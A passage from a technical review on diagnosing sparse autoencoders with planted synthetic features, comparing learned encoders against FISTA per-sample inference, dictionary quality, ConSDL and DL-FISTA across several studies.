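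The first step moves the code a little further in the direction it was already going. The factor $m$ starts at 0 and grows towards 1, which makes the method converge faster. In the second step, the expression in brackets after $W_{\text{dec}}^\top$ is the part of the input that the code doesn't reconstruct yet. A latent's activation rises if the latent's direction has a positive dot product with this remainder and falls if the dot product is negative. FISTA then subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from every activation and sets negative results to zero. The step size $\eta$ is 1 divided by the square of the largest singular value of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is small enough to guarantee convergence.

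The code starts at zero, so the first iteration is a one-pass encoder whose rows are the decoder directions. Later iterations add explaining away, which a one-pass encoder can't do.

The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows how this works. Feature 1 has a coefficient of 1, feature 2 has 0.4, and feature 3 is inactive. With $\lambda = 0.05$, FISTA gives these activations:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
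|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 iteration | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0 |
| After 3 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0 |
| After 4 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0 |
| At convergence | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After refitting | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

Latent 2 is silent at first and starts to fire once latent 1 explains part of the input. At convergence the right latents are firing, but the penalty has made both activations 0.1 too small. Refitting removes this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and adjusting only the latents that already fire to minimise the reconstruction error.

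Refitting has a unique answer only if the directions of the firing latents are linearly independent, which requires no more firing latents than dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders fired about 90 latents in 47 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of strengths can fit the input equally well.

FISTA can also start from the trained encoder's code instead of from zero. This makes little difference to the test because the objective is convex, so both starting points lead to the same minimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found identical scores after 100 iterations. With ten iterations or fewer, starting from the encoder's code gave a modest advantage for TopK and almost none for the other designs.

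### What each outcome means

| Direction score | Effect of replacing the encoder | Scores with the planted directions | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large improvement | High | Encoder |
| High | Little change, because scores were already high | High | None |
| High for one latent | That latent still misfires | High | Another latent's direction |
| Middling | Some improvement | High | Both, or a dictionary with some good and some bad directions |
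| Low | Little change | High | Dictionary |
| Any | Little change | Low | Inference method, its penalty, or data that are too hard |

Absorption can produce the third outcome. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction, FISTA, like the encoder, leaves the parent's latent off when both features are active, even though the parent's latent has the right direction. When FISTA uses the planted directions instead, both latents fire, so the error is in the direction of the child's latent.

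The last outcome can occur when too many features are active for the number of dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and ran FISTA with the true dictionary. Recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions passed about $2k \ln(N/k)$, for $k$ active features out of $N$. This threshold is 46 dimensions for 10 active features out of 100, and about 420 for 34 out of 16,384, as in SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions. They tested the formula with only 50 to 200 features and random directions, so it is a rough guide for larger or more structured data.

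### Known codes, known dictionary, or neither

O'Neill and colleagues ran three experiments on their data with 16 features in 8 dimensions.

In the first, they trained encoders directly on the true codes, without a decoder. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached a code correlation about 0.1 higher than an ordinary one-layer encoder did. Because the ordinary encoder was also trained on the true codes, its lower score can't be due to a bad dictionary or a misleading training loss. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions.

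When the swap test shows that the encoder is at fault, this experiment helps explain why. If a one-layer encoder trained on the true codes does much better than the original, the original was badly trained. If it does no better, a one-layer encoder is probably too simple for the task. On SynthSAEBench, the high scores of the supervised probes suggest that training accounts for much of the problem.

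In the second experiment, they fixed the decoder at the true directions and trained encoders to minimise reconstruction error. The encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the ordinary one, and per-sample inference scored highest, at about 0.75.

That is a low score for a perfect dictionary. By the rule above, reliable recovery would take about 10 dimensions, and there were only 8. Half of the coefficients were also negative, which limits a ReLU latent to about 0.73. The optimisation as written allows negative activations, which may explain part of its lead over the encoders.

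In the third experiment, the autoencoders learned both the encoder and the dictionary. Replacing the encoder with per-sample inference after training now made little difference. Sparse coding, which uses per-sample inference throughout training, had a code correlation more than 10 percent higher than the other methods and learned better directions than the ordinary autoencoder. Per-sample inference therefore helped when the dictionary was correct, but did little for one learned with an ordinary encoder.

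### When the directions are good, better inference pays

Choi and colleagues ran the swap on much larger data, with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample. They froze the decoders of trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders and ran 50 FISTA iterations on each sample. The table lists their results for equally common features, ordered by direction score. The last column shows what fraction of the gap to a perfect code correlation the swap closed.

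| Design | Planted features | Direction score | Code correlation, encoder | Code correlation, FISTA | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
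| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

The first row is the clearest example of a faulty encoder. The decoder's directions are almost exact, but the encoder's codes are far from correct, and FISTA removes most of that error using the same dictionary. In the last row, the direction score is barely above that of arbitrary vectors, and better inference does not help.

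The same pattern appeared when some features were much more common than others. FISTA closed 57 percent of the gap with a TopK dictionary whose direction score was 0.943, but only 17 percent with one whose score was 0.755.

Choi and colleagues report code correlation but not firing precision or recall, so we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement comes from better timing, though some of it probably does. On these data, a latent that fired on exactly the right samples would have a code correlation of about 0.94 even if its strengths were random, and the encoder in the first row scored only 0.833. That encoder's L0 was 67.4, so it had about seven more false alarms than misses per sample. After the swap, L0 was 63.8 and the excess was about four.

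The middle rows are harder to interpret because they are averages over latents that may differ. A direction score of 0.777 could mean that every direction is moderately wrong, or that about three quarters are exact and the rest are no better than chance. In the second case, the code correlation could not rise much above 0.75, and the 0.672 that FISTA reached would be close to the limit. The encoder would then be the cause of many of the errors, even though the swap closed only 26 percent of the gap. Scoring each latent before and after the swap would distinguish these cases.

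### When the dictionary is poor

Barin-Pacela and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They blame the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder barely helps. For most of their autoencoders, the code correlation was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with the original encoder, and it stayed in that range when they used FISTA with the frozen decoder instead. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, the correlation was at least 0.95 at every size they tested, from 50 to 10,000 features.

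Their decoders had the right lengths but the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Rescaling the decoder directions, or matching their lengths to the true ones, made no difference.

The encoders were also choosing the wrong latents. Ten of the 5,000 features were active on each sample:

| Design | Latents firing | Support precision | Correct firings per sample |
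|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.009 | About 1 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.005 | About 1.5 |
| TopK | About 10 | 0.03 | About 0.3 |

This is why refitting the strengths generally made their codes worse. Only TopK's choice of latents was of any use.

The swap barely helps compared with using the true dictionary, but it does have some effect. The main experiments used only one FISTA penalty, 0.1, so the researchers also tried values from 0.001 to 2. At the best value, about 0.5, the swap raised the code correlation of some autoencoders with 5,000 latents from about 0.25 to 0.4.

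The results for TopK with 100 features fit the pattern Choi and colleagues found. That dictionary had an average cosine of 0.93, and FISTA reached a code correlation of about 0.87 with it. TopK's own encoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment on data of the same size. So replacing the encoder with FISTA helped a lot in the one case where the dictionary's directions were good. The two studies disagree mainly because Choi and colleagues had several nearly perfect dictionaries, while most of those in the other study were poor.

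In their main account, Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that TopK's advantage disappears with thousands of features, but one of their captions lists a cosine above 0.9 for TopK at every size. If the caption were right, better inference should have helped at large sizes too. The main account fits the other results better.

A plausible reason the large dictionaries were so poor is that they had too little training data. The experiments on size used 5,000 samples, so with 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appeared only about ten times. Choi and colleagues trained on a million samples, so even in their largest uniform dataset, each feature appeared nearly 5,000 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did vary the amount of data, but only with 100 features. Their dictionary-learning method, DL-FISTA, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary, scored about 0.5 with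 ten appearances per feature and 0.98 with a hundred.

More data did not fix the ordinary autoencoders in that experiment. ReLU and TopK stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1. So although a lack of data may explain the poor dictionaries with thousands of features, it can't explain all the errors with 100.

### A poor encoder can cause a poor dictionary

The swap test identifies which part is wrong at the end of training, but not what made it wrong. Each decoder update depends on the encoder's codes, so if the wrong latents fire, the update changes the wrong directions. The encoder may therefore have caused a low direction score even if replacing it with better inference after training can't raise the score.

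We can test this by using per-sample inference during training and checking whether the directions improve. Choi and colleagues do this with a method called ConSDL, which changes three things:

- FISTA finds the codes for every batch, so there is no encoder to train.
- The method refits the strengths of the firing latents before each update to the decoder.
- An extra loss penalises latents that fire on the same sample and have very similar directions.

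ConSDL recovered both directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four levels of imbalance between common and rare features. It succeeded even with 12,288 equally common features, where TopK had recovered almost nothing, so the data in that setting were sufficient to learn the right dictionary.

Per-sample inference may not account for all of the improvement, because the other two changes also matter. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different random starts on Pythia-160M activations. With per-sample inference alone, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.29. Refitting raised this to 0.84 but left about 3,200 of the 12,288 latents as near-duplicates of others. The similarity penalty removed the duplicates and lowered the cosine slightly, to 0.81.

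This agreement between training runs is useful for language models, where the true directions are unknown. In the synthetic experiments, agreement between runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. Agreement can't entirely replace the direction score, because two runs could make the same mistake. Absorption and hedging lower the training loss, so they are likely to recur across runs.

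Training is slower without an encoder. The table gives times per token on Pythia-160M activations, in microseconds, excluding the time to run the language model:

| Design | Training, 3,072 latents | Training, 12,288 latents | Encoding, 3,072 latents | Encoding, 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Matching pursuit | 2.23 | 7.14 | 2.38 | 31.06 |
| ConSDL | 3.00 | 10.45 | 2.28 | 8.22 |

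ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as a ReLU autoencoder and almost sixty times as long to encode new inputs. Training on 500 million tokens with 12,288 latents would take about an hour and a half instead of eight minutes. That is practical for a small model, but Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

Other approaches keep more of the ordinary autoencoder. Choi and colleagues describe work by Joung and Bae (2026), who keep a learned encoder but refine its codes iteratively while learning the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from a trained decoder. With 100 features, DL-FISTA reached a code correlation of 0.94 after five rounds of updates from TopK's decoder, and after about 50 from a random start. Both starts ended at the same score.

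Dictionary learning with FISTA (DL-FISTA) isn't always reliable, however. Its code correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and Choi and colleagues could not get stable results from it in their own settings. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on DL-FISTA codes averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for TopK and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. These gains are small, and classification accuracy is weak evidence about individual latents because a classifier can combine many of them.

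### Combinations missing from training

An encoder can also score well on firing in ordinary test samples but fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by restricting which features could appear together. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The task was to predict from the codes whether feature 1 had a coefficient above 0.5.

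With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97 percent accuracy on the new combinations at every size. DL-FISTA reached 92 percent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 percent for a linear classifier on the raw activations. The autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

In a smaller example, three features shared two dimensions, and the training data contained features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An encoder with an extra hidden layer of 256 units recovered the coefficients almost perfectly on the combinations it had trained on. On samples with features 1 and 3, it produced codes for the training combinations instead, so it got the active features wrong.

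The larger encoder had learned which codes were likely as well as how to infer them. FISTA has no learned parameters apart from the dictionary, so it treats seen and unseen combinations alike. In the larger experiments, replacing the encoder with FISTA tended to help most on the unseen combinations.

The usual evaluation misses this problem because its samples come from the same generator as the training data. Planted features make it easy to draw another test set in which the features are active independently, or in which some pairs appear together that never did in training. If firing precision or recall drops on the new set but the FISTA scores don't, the encoder depends on the feature combinations in the training data.

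### Does better inference overfit interference?

Matching pursuit's results on SynthSAEBench raise the concern that more powerful inference methods in general might exploit chance overlaps between directions instead of finding the active features.

The results of Choi and colleagues show that this can happen with FISTA when the dictionary is poor:

| Design and data | Direction score | Variance explained, before and after | Code correlation, before and after |
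|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 equally common features | 0.983 | 0.659 to 0.885 | 0.833 to 0.975 |
| TopK, 9,216 equally common features | 0.227 | 0.403 to 0.427 | 0.048 to 0.048 |
| TopK, 9,216 features, very unequal frequencies | 0.445 | 0.113 to 0.271 | 0.230 to 0.238 |
| ReLU, 3,072 features, unequal frequencies | 0.702 | 0.512 to 0.476 | 0.564 to 0.605 |

FISTA improved both reconstruction and code correlation when the dictionary's directions were good. When they were poor, it improved reconstruction by combining the wrong directions differently, but the codes hardly changed. In the last row, the codes improved although reconstruction got worse. L0 also fell from 120 to 69, so the original encoder had probably been firing many latents that helped reconstruct the input but did not match active features.

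FISTA also has some protection against overfitting that matching pursuit lacks. Matching pursuit can't drop a latent once it has selected it, so an early mistake affects every later step. FISTA adjusts all the activations together and can switch a latent off again, and its penalty discourages extra activations. The poor firing of latents under matching pursuit is therefore not strong evidence against FISTA, though running FISTA on SynthSAEBench would be a useful check.

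O'Neill and colleagues addressed a related worry about learned encoders, that a more powerful one would find features people can't interpret. They trained three methods on GPT-2 activations and used automated labels to predict when each latent fires. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both an ordinary encoder and sparse coding. The more powerful encoder's latents were easier to label, but this doesn't rule out overfitting, because the labels came from each latent's strongest activations and false alarms caused by interference are often weak.

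Planted features allow a more direct check. If replacing the encoder improves reconstruction but not firing precision or recall, the new codes are probably fitting interference. If it raises precision with the same L0 and decoder, the new method is finding active features that the encoder missed.
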